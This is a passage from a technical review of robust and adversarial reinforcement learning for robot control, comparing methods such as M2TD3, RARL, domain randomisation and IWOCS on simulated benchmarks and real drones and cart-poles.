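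M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomisation is much less certain. It is clear on Ant, where M2TD3 returned 2,323 and domain randomisation returned 20. The lead is less than two standard errors on Walker and less than one on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation was slightly ahead, by less than one standard error. In the average case, domain randomisation scored higher than M2TD3 on all five robots, though its lead is uncertain on Walker and the humanoid.

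RARL also beat TD3 in the worst case on every robot but the humanoid, by roughly three to five standard errors. The gains were real but small. On HalfCheetah the worst-case return rose from −546 to −212, compared with 2,032 for M2TD3. The price was high, because RARL's average return on the same robot was 207 and TD3's was 2,351. Zouitine and colleagues cite such results as examples of robust policies that may be of little practical use. (Their text names HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker as the robots on which RARL beat domain randomisation in the worst case, but in their tables domain randomisation leads on those three.)

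Standard training does not always match robust training. TD3 performed clearly worse than M2TD3, and PPO performed clearly worse than domain randomisation on the cart-pole. It is harder to explain why the other robust methods improved so little on standard training.

### An adversary of the wrong kind

Some evidence supports the idea that training against an adversary prepares a controller only for the kind of disturbance that adversary applies. RAP's adversaries alter commands, and RAP gained nothing under taps. NR-MDP's adversary also alters commands. On the RRLS mesh, which varies masses and friction, NR-MDP's mean worst-case score was below TD3's on every robot.

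How often the disturbance changes can also differ between training and testing. RARL's adversary can apply a different force at every step, but the mesh keeps the physics constant throughout a run. A controller that guards against constantly changing forces may be too cautious for a robot that is merely heavier than expected. M2TD3 keeps the physics constant during each training episode and did much better than RARL, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

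The explanation cannot be complete, however. On the cart-pole, RARL at 0.5 and 1.0 coped far better than PPO with changed parameters, although its adversary only pushes on the pole. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, a paper from a 2021 workshop, offer stronger evidence. They added an adversary to SAC that never touches the simulator. It acts only when the critic learns from a stored transition, by shifting the next state a little. The critic's target, without the entropy term, becomes

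$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q(s'+\delta(s,a),\,a')\big],\qquad \lVert\delta(s,a)\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where the policy chooses $a'$ after seeing the shifted state. The adversary computes $\delta$ with a linear rule and learns to lower the estimated return. The limit $\varepsilon$ was $e^{-5}\approx0.0067$. Because the program normalised the states, this is probably less than 1% of the usual spread of a reading.

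The next tests scaled the robots' masses or friction, which had stayed fixed during training for both plain SAC and the adversarial version. Adversarial training raised the return over a wider range of masses and friction on Hopper, Walker and Ant, but did not help on HalfCheetah or the humanoid. Replacing the adversary with random noise gave less consistent gains, so the adversary contributed more than extra variety in the data.

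### Too weak or too strong

RAP's adversaries may have been too weak. Its nominal error stayed close to PPO's at every adversary scale, so the adversaries never made the task much harder. Glossop and colleagues give no unit for the scale, but if it is newtons, the strongest adversary could add about 1 N to the command. PPO, trained without an adversary, withstood a constant push of about 5 N, so training against a 1 N adversary would have added little.

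RARL had the opposite problem at its higher strengths. Stanton and colleagues suggest choosing the strongest adversary that doesn't noticeably reduce nominal performance. A designer can do this without knowing the test faults, because nominal return is visible during training.

The rule would exclude all four RARL agents in the cart-pole table. Even the agent trained against the weakest adversary had more than twice PPO's nominal error, and it showed no consistent benefit. Other adversary strengths between 0.1 and 0.5 might have worked better, but four agents without repeated training runs are not enough evidence to tell whether a good setting exists.

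The right adversary strength also varies between robots. Stanton and colleagues used a single $\varepsilon$ for all five robots and could not find a value that worked well on all of them. They say that applying their rule to HalfCheetah and the humanoid would have produced a policy similar to plain SAC's. A robust algorithm thus performs the same as a standard one when its adversary is weak, and may perform worse when the adversary is strong.

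### Training with a second player

Training the controller and adversary together can also fail, whatever the adversary's strength. Zouitine and colleagues warn that gradient-based methods such as RARL and NR-MDP may settle at a point that does not solve the game between the two. In their runs on Walker, RARL learned slowly and stabilised only near the end of the five million steps. RARL's poor results on the undisturbed cart-pole also suggest that training failed, because a good cautious policy should still balance the pole.

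One way to test this explanation is to remove the second player. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, propose a method called IWOCS (incremental worst-case search) that does so:

1. Train a default policy with domain randomisation.
2. Search the uncertainty set for the physics in which the current controller does worst.
3. Train an ordinary SAC policy for that physics alone, and add it to a collection.
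4. In each state, follow the policy whose critic predicts the lowest return. If none of the critics has enough experience of similar states, use the default policy.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the search finds no worse physics, or the training budget runs out.

Each round of training is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem because no opponent changes while the policy learns. The search for physics settings that make the policy perform poorly can use a method that can handle many local minima.

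IWOCS was tested on six MuJoCo robots with two or three uncertain parameters, eleven tests in all. The scores for the other methods came from the M2TD3 paper by Tanabe and colleagues. On the same scale as in RRLS, the version of IWOCS that searched a grid averaged 2.04 in the worst case, compared with 1 for M2TD3, 0.70 for domain randomisation and 0.00 for RARL. IWOCS split the same total number of training steps among its policies, so its higher score did not come from longer training.

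This result supports the view that robust control does not need a two-player game, but the average exaggerates IWOCS's lead over M2TD3. Nearly all of the lead comes from the two hopper tests and the pendulum test, where IWOCS scores 6.52, 4.94 and 2.82. Its mean across the other eight tests is 1.02, almost the same as M2TD3's. IWOCS also uses SAC where M2TD3 uses TD3, and its final controller combines several policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the second player.

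On Ant with three uncertain parameters, RARL scored −1.28 in the results of Tanabe and colleagues but 0.44 in RRLS. That difference is larger than the gap between TD3 and M2TD3. The two groups used similar uncertainty sets, so much of the difference may come from how each implemented RARL, whether in the code, the tuning or the adversary.

### Tasks with little to gain

On some tests, a robust algorithm has almost no room to improve on a standard one. Action noise of 3 N raised PPO's RMSE on the cart-pole by only about 0.05, so even an algorithm that removed this effect completely would be hard to distinguish from PPO in so few runs. This is probably the simplest reason RAP did not stand out under action noise.

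This explanation cannot account for the results under taps. Domain randomisation removed most of PPO's error there, so controllers that perform much better exist, but RAP and the weaker versions of RARL did not find them.

Zouitine and colleagues suggest that training for the worst case adds little on HalfCheetah because the robot is naturally well balanced, and Stanton and colleagues also found no benefit from their adversary on it. But TD3's worst-case return was −546, while domain randomisation reached 2,211. The robot evidently benefits from training with varied physics, and also training for the worst case makes no clear difference.

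### Robustness from entropy

A standard algorithm may also become somewhat robust without any adversary. SAC is the clearest candidate because its objective includes an entropy term that rewards random actions. In the IWOCS paper, Zouitine and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine that this kind of objective yields a locally robust policy, meaning one that is robust to limited changes in the MDP it trained on.

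A single decision is enough to show the connection between randomness and worst cases. For any policy $\pi$ in a given state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)=\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a)-\beta\ln q(a)\big]$$

where $q$ can be any probability distribution over the actions. The left side is SAC's objective for one step. The right side is a worst case in which an adversary chooses $q$ and thereby changes the rewards. The more probability it gives an action, the less that action earns. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, it can only make one action worse by making another better. Its most damaging choice is $q=\pi$, which targets whatever the policy does most often.

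Suppose that a push to the left earns 1, a push to the right earns 0.9, and $\beta=0.2$. If we count the adversary's changes relative to an even split between the two pushes, the adversary can reduce the reward of a policy that always pushes left by $0.2\ln2\approx0.14$, to 0.86. The policy that maximizes SAC's objective pushes left 62% of the time. It earns 0.962 without an adversary, about 0.04 less than always pushing left, but at least 0.956 with one, compared with 0.86.

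In the example, $\beta$ determines which changes the adversary can make, so the designer cannot choose a range of pole lengths to protect against. The guarantee also applies to the random policy and may not hold if a tester runs SAC deterministically. The argument does not cover false sensor readings, because it assumes that the policy receives the true state.

The effect seems modest in experiments. Stanton and colleagues trained plain SAC with an entropy weight of 0.2, as in the example, and its return on Hopper still dropped substantially when they reduced friction. Entropy also doesn't explain the cart-pole results very well. PPO led in six of the main tests and SAC in none, even though PPO's basic objective has no entropy term (some implementations add one).

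### Controllers that start with a model

Classical control offers another example of robustness without a robust objective. LQR minimises a quadratic cost for one linear model and ignores uncertainty. Yet a textbook result shows that an LQR controller that acts continuously and knows the exact state keeps a linear system stable even if the motor delivers only slightly more than half of each command.

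Yuan and colleagues found signs of such a margin on the cart-pole. LQR still balanced the pole when its model overestimated the physical parameters by 150%. They gave the same wrong model to GP-MPC, their planning controller, which corrects it with a statistical method called a Gaussian process. After learning, it moved the cart-pole almost exactly as LQR did with the correct parameters.

Both controllers did better than RAP under changed pole lengths, even though they had no robust training and RAP had trained against adversaries.

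However, both model-based controllers started with equations of the right form, even when the numbers in them were wrong, whereas PPO and RAP had to learn everything from experience. Before any training, GP-MPC performed as well as the reinforcement learning agents did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated data. It reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less, which Yuan and colleagues attribute largely to the model. LQR still had relatively large tracking errors on the planar quadrotor, because a linear model describes fast manoeuvres poorly.

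### Who has seen the test conditions?

The comparison in RRLS has a similar fairness problem. M2TD3 and domain randomisation train on masses and friction values from the same set that the test mesh covers, while TD3 trains only on the nominal robot. For Hopper, the nominal torso mass lies outside the test range, so every test uses a torso mass that TD3 never trained on. TD3's low score reflects this missing information as well as the lack of a robust objective.

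The information is useful in practice, since an engineer who knows that a robot will carry different loads should train it with different loads. But a test of whether a worst-case objective helps should compare M2TD3 with domain randomisation, because both methods can train on the same altered physics. In that comparison, M2TD3 averaged 1 against domain randomisation's 0.52 in the worst case, but 1 against 1.68 in the average case, and its worst-case lead was secure only on Ant. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, most of the gain over TD3 seems to come from training on altered physics. On Ant, domain randomisation gained almost nothing in the worst case, so the worst-case objective accounts for the gain there.

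Stanton and colleagues compared a standard algorithm, SAC, with an adversarial version of it on more even terms. They trained both only on the nominal robots, spent the same amount of computation tuning each, and used a single set of settings for each across all tasks. The adversarial version still did better on three of five robots. This is good evidence that an adversary can provide a benefit beyond extra information about the test.

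The original papers on RARL and RAP also reported gains, which Yuan and colleagues summarise as robustness in simulation to parameter mismatch and to specific disturbances. The cart-pole results show that these gains don't automatically carry over to a new task. They don't refute the earlier findings, because the robots, adversaries and tuning were different.

### Four other algorithms in Robust-Gymnasium

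The 2025 tests by Gu and colleagues include robust algorithms that the earlier studies left out. One is OMPO (occupancy-matching policy optimisation), which the team trained on Ant with varying gravity and wind, and on Hopper with varying torso and foot lengths. OMPO was designed to handle this kind of change in dynamics, but it performed significantly worse than when trained in a constant environment.

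The other three algorithms controlled a robot arm. RSC (robust state-confounded SAC) comes from work on misleading correlations, DBC (deep bisimulation for control) is designed to ignore irrelevant details of the scene, and ATLA trains against false sensor readings. In separate tasks, the arm had to open a door whose distance and handle height varied together, and lift an object whose position and colour varied together. RSC had the steadiest rewards of the three, but it generates extra data during training, and Gu and colleagues say its efficiency may need improvement.

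These results do not change the earlier comparison of standard and robust algorithms, because Gu and colleagues tested PPO and SAC on other tasks. We cannot tell whether PPO would have lost more performance than OMPO under the same wind, or whether plain SAC would have opened fewer doors than RSC. The ranking of the robust algorithms also fits the earlier pattern, since RSC did best against the kind of correlated change it was designed for. ATLA was tested with moved doors and recoloured objects instead of false readings, so its weaker result is little evidence of how it would handle the sensor errors that made every agent fail on the cart-pole.

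## Does training under disturbance help?

Glossop and colleagues tried two ways of training cart-pole controllers with disturbances to prepare them for faults. Adding white noise during training mostly made the controllers worse, but training on cart-poles of many sizes and weights made PPO far more robust.

### White noise during training

The noise experiment used PPO and RAP, which the group considered its best standard and best robust algorithm. The group trained each for one million steps at several levels of white noise, then tested every policy at several levels, one disturbance site at a time. The policies trained without noise usually had the highest scores, even in noisy tests.

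How much training with noise lowered scores depended on where the noise was applied. With dynamics noise, scores fell gradually as the training noise increased, and heavy training noise brought only a slight gain in the noisiest tests. Training with action noise made no difference except at a few high levels, where scores collapsed. Training with any observation noise reduced scores to nearly zero.

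The group also trained PPO with dynamics noise for 1.5 and 2 million steps, because noisy tasks might take longer to learn. The longer training made these policies worse, and their small advantage in the noisiest tests shrank.

Glossop and colleagues offer the possible explanation that the agent fails to learn two systems at once, the cart-pole and the noise. In her earlier account, Glossop suggests that the model may lack the capacity for both, and says this needs more study. This conjecture is doubtful because each draw of white noise is independent of the last. The agent can learn only the spread of the noise, and a larger network could not predict it any better.

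The collapse with observation noise looks more like a failure of training. PPO policies trained with clean sensors coped well with white noise on their observations, so suitable policies exist and PPO can find them. Noise during training may keep PPO from finding them by making the critic's estimates unreliable, if the critic also receives the noisy observations. This is also a conjecture, but it is easy to test by giving the critic the true state during training.

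The result for action noise is less surprising, since mild action noise adds little to PPO's own exploration noise.

### Cart-poles of many sizes

For domain randomisation, the group trained PPO with three ranges of physical parameters. The last two rows of this table show the altered cart-poles used in testing, assuming the tests scale all three parameters together.

| Cart-pole | Pole length | Pole mass | Cart mass |
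|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Low range | 0.3–0.7 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Middle range | 0.1–1.0 | 0.01–0.5 | 0.1–2.0 |
| High range | 0.1–3.0 | 0.01–2.0 | 0.1–4.0 |
| Test, × 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Test, × 8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 |

The scores are RMSE, so lower is better.

| Test | No randomisation | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.179 ± 0.092 | 0.148 ± 0.074 | 0.160 ± 0.087 | 0.276 ± 0.043 |
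| Parameters × 1.5 | 17.272 ± 2.883 | 11.379 ± 3.166 | 0.325 ± 0.070 | 0.181 ± 0.047 |
| Parameters × 8 | 6.876 ± 0.639 | 6.133 ± 0.787 | 5.058 ± 1.089 | 3.638 ± 0.896 |
| Noise on observations and actions | 2.531 ± 5.961 | 0.501 ± 0.108 | 0.629 ± 0.100 | 0.347 ± 0.038 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.582 ± 7.703 | 9.987 ± 6.934 | 2.349 ± 1.954 | 1.511 ± 0.566 |

When the test parameters are 1.5 times their default values, most of the improvement comes from widening the training range from low to middle. The test cart-pole is longer and heavier than any in the low range but falls within the middle range, so the improvement seems to come from training on similar systems. At eight times the default values, the test cart-pole is outside even the high range, and every policy does badly.

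Coverage cannot explain the improvement under taps, because no policy trained with taps. Glossop and colleagues suggest that wide randomisation also works as a regulariser, keeping the policy from fitting one system too closely. Stronger damping may be part of the explanation. A fixed linear policy damps short poles more strongly than long ones, so one that adequately damps a pole of length 3.0 damps the default pole about $\sqrt{6}\approx2.4$ times as strongly, which should help after a tap. The damping explanation is a guess, because nobody has measured the gains of these policies.

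Training on the high range raised nominal RMSE from 0.179 to 0.276. This increase is small compared with the gains, and the choice of range may explain it. Only about 14% of the poles drawn from the high range are shorter than the default pole, and fewer than 5% are lighter. The default cart-pole is therefore an unusual case for this policy, which did better with parameters 1.5 times as large.

It is unclear why ordinary PPO has a lower error at 8 times the default parameters than at 1.5 times. The longer pole falls more slowly, which may help, and the heavier cart may also contribute because the same force accelerates it only an eighth as much.

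### Why fixed changes may teach more than fresh noise

White noise changes at every control step, while a randomised pole keeps its length for a whole episode. That difference affects what there is to learn. Suppose that near the upright position the cart-pole follows $s_{t+1}=As_t+BF_t+w_t$, where $w_t$ is fresh noise with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and that the future cost from a state $s$ is $s^\top P s$ plus a constant. The expected future cost after a force $F$ is

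$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_{t+1}^\top P s_{t+1}\big]=(As+BF)^\top P\,(As+BF)+\mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma)$$

The noise adds the last term, which makes every policy's score worse but does not change the best command, because it does not contain $F$. In this model, a policy therefore learns nothing more from training with force noise than from training without it.

Randomising the physics changes $A$ and $B$, which changes the best command. For example, suppose a system has a single state variable $s$, its next error is $1.2s+bF$, and the controller chooses $F$ to minimise the expected squared error.

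- If $b=1$, the best command is $F=-1.2s$, with or without added noise.
- If $b$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 and the controller does not know which, the best command is the more cautious $F=-0.96s$. This cuts the average squared error by 20% compared with $-1.2s$.
- If the controller can work out $b$ from earlier steps, it can use $-2.4s$ or $-0.8s$ and remove the error completely.

A policy without memory can learn the cautious rule, and a policy with memory could learn to identify the system. Memory doesn't give a comparable benefit against force noise drawn independently at each step. Suppose a steady unknown push acts on the cart, and each step gives an estimate of it with an independent error of 2 N. After 25 steps the average is accurate to about 0.4 N, and the controller can cancel nearly all of the push. With independent draws, the controller can't use the last 25 forces to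 predict the next one.

Despite this argument, strong noise could still change the best policy, because the study's reward is close to a quadratic cost only for small errors and real motors have a maximum force. The argument also explains only why noise need not help, not why it did harm. The two experiments used different scores, and one disturbed forces or readings while the other disturbed masses and lengths. A cleaner comparison would train PPO with random forces of the same strength in two sets of runs, drawn once per episode in one set and once per step in the other.

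### Noise that did help

Fresh noise in training can sometimes help. Gu and colleagues trained two safe-learning algorithms, PCRPO and CRPO, on a simulated two-legged walker. Both algorithms are designed to earn reward while keeping a safety cost within a limit. Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to either the actions or the safety cost that the agent observed. CRPO's performance fell quickly, but PCRPO did better with the noise than without it. They suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance in training may improve performance overall.

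Noise of 0.3 on the observations, however, lowered the reward of both algorithms. Because the protocol applies the noise in both training and testing, the PCRPO result is also more about learning than about tolerance of faults. The noise may have helped PCRPO to explore. Gu and colleagues found a similar hint on HalfCheetah, where agents trained with noisy rewards sometimes did better in tests without disturbance. PPO also lost less performance to noise on that task if it had trained with it.

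The reason noise can help is clearer for camera images. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into robot movements. Changing the simulated background or camera position at every frame raised success on a real robot by roughly 3–8%. When the background keeps changing, the model learns to ignore it. A cart-pole policy needs all four of its readings, so it cannot handle noise by ignoring the noisy ones.

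### Randomised physics on real machines

The most informative hardware test changed one parameter at a time. In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with PPO in simulation and flew them on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, with no further training. They first measured the drone's mass, inertia, motor response time and thrust coefficient, which relates rotor speed to thrust. When they trained with all four measured values and randomised none, the drone followed a figure-eight with an average horizontal error of 0.028 m. The table gives the error in metres when one parameter was changed in training.

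| Parameter | Calibrated, ±10% | Calibrated, ±30% | 30% too high, fixed | 30% too high, ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.041 | 0.066 | Failed | Failed |
| Inertia | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| Motor response time | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.044 |
| Thrust coefficient | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.107 | 0.035 |

When the simulator was already accurate, randomising any parameter made the real drone less precise, and a wider range reduced precision further. When the thrust coefficient was wrong by 30%, randomisation cut the error from 0.107 m to 0.035 m. Randomisation did not make up for a wrong mass. For the other two parameters, the error was mild and randomisation made it slightly worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that engineers should measure what they can and randomise only sensitive parameters that they cannot measure well.

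That advice is sensible, but the small differences in the table are uncertain. With ±30% randomisation, the policy centred on the wrong thrust coefficient had a smaller error than the one centred on the right value, 0.035 m against 0.050 m. Chance in training is the only obvious explanation, and the group flew only one of the three policies trained for each setting. The error also measures only horizontal distance, so it leaves out mistakes in height.

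The benefit of randomisation depends on how uncertain the physics is at test time. In the simulation study *GzDRL* (2026), which appears to contradict these flights, a drone had to balance a pendulum, and randomising mass, inertia and motor response by ±10% raised the average test reward from 440 to 643. That test consisted of 1,000 episodes with randomised parameters, while Chen and colleagues tested on one real drone whose parameters they knew. During training, the randomised policy in *GzDRL* earned slightly less than the policy trained without randomisation, 398 against 428.

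Results from a physical cart-pole are less clear-cut. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained separate policies for balancing the pole and for swinging it up from below. They trained the balancing policy on an accurate model with no randomisation, and it worked on the real machine, where it recovered from hand taps that tipped the pole by up to about 14°.

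Xu and Tran's first swing-up policy reversed the motor so violently that it broke a cart wheel in about two seconds. They then smoothed the commands with a filter and tried several forms of randomisation, most of them with ranges that widened gradually during training. They tested every policy on the real machine in the laboratory, and only the one trained with three motor parameters randomised by ±5% succeeded. Policies trained with four parameters or all of them randomised by ±10% failed, as did those trained without randomisation.

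This suggests that the amount of randomisation has to be right, but it doesn't show which change mattered, because the successful policy differed from the four-parameter one in the number of parameters, the width of the ranges and how fast the ranges widened. Xu and Tran could not train matching versions of the successful policy without randomisation or without the gradual widening, and they describe their evidence as a limited campaign.

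The simulations would have been a poor guide to the laboratory results. In the hardest simulated test, the policy trained with all parameters randomised got the pole near upright in 88 of 100 runs, and the policy trained with none randomised did so in 83, yet neither could do it in the laboratory. Another policy had the highest average reward but never got the pole up, even in simulation.

*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) removed one group of randomised factors at a time from the training of an excavator controller. Success fell below 70% without varied soil or varied obstacles, and to about 80% without varied camera settings. The tests ran in simulation, so they show which variation matters when the simulated soil changes, but are only indirect evidence of what matters on a building site.

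### Sensor noise, pushes and delay in current practice

Robot builders routinely train with the kinds of disturbance that hurt PPO on the cart-pole. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) trains a robot hand to turn objects to a chosen position. During training, it adds errors of about 10 mm and 5° to the object's measured pose, delays the measurement by up to 150 ms, and replaces 3% of readings with the previous one. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) pushes its simulated robot every two to three seconds and delays motor commands by up to 10 ms.

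A list of training settings cannot show how much each one contributes to success on the real robot, but the settings do include ways to avoid the problems in the cart-pole experiment. One is to train without disturbances first and add them afterwards, as Glossop proposed. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) does this with pushes, which begin only after 130,000 steps and reach full strength at 170,000.

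One way to train under disturbance is to add noise to the policy's observations but give the critic clean information. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) trains a humanoid robot this way. The critic does not run on the finished robot, so it can use any information available in the simulator. Clean information is not always better for the critic, since the group that developed ATLA got better results with a critic that saw the false readings.

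Many of these disturbances also stay constant for a while. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* and the dexterous manipulation recipe draw the delay once per episode. In *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025), each simulated copy of the robot keeps its own joint stiffness and damping throughout training, between 0.3 and 3 times the default, while noise on observations and actions changes at every step.

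One comparison in Chen and colleagues' flights is relevant to delay. When the controller ran at 50 commands per second instead of 100, and so reacted to new information half as often, the error on the figure-eight doubled from 0.028 m to 0.056 m.

They also disagree with Xu and Tran about filters. A low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes in the command, protected the cart's wheels. On the drone, every flight with such a filter failed, and a training penalty on abrupt changes in command worked much better. Filters delay commands, which may be a bigger problem for a fast drone than for a slow swing-up.

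### Memory and state estimation

If a constant fault leaves traces in a robot's motion, a controller can use them. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the policy receives the hidden parameters, such as a mass, as an extra input during training. On the real robot, where these parameters are unavailable, a second component estimates them from recent observations. A simpler option is to give the policy a memory so that it can learn to infer the missing information itself. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that researchers often combine randomised training with LSTMs for this purpose. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, adds that memory can reveal velocities and contacts that a single observation does not contain.

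Unlike with force noise, memory helps against sensor noise even when the noise is drawn independently at every step, because the true state still follows the physics. The state estimation that Glossop recommended relies on this. The in-hand system uses a version of it to estimate the object's velocity from a series of noisy, delayed positions.

So far, theory supports these remedies more strongly than hardware tests do. Even for linear systems, the best kind of policy for randomised physics is an open question, and *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) calls for more work on it. Chen and colleagues found that removing velocity from the policy's inputs made simulated flight much worse, which shows the value of a good velocity estimate. But adding the previous command, a minimal form of memory, also made flight slightly worse. On the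 real drone, they compared their policy with DATT, which estimates disturbances during flight and adapts to them. On a slow figure-eight, DATT's error was 0.050 m and their policy's was 0.016 m. DATT failed at both higher speeds. They warn that the comparison may be unfair because the two policies used different simulators, models and inputs. A fair test would fly the same policy with and without the estimator, under a constant wind and under gusts.
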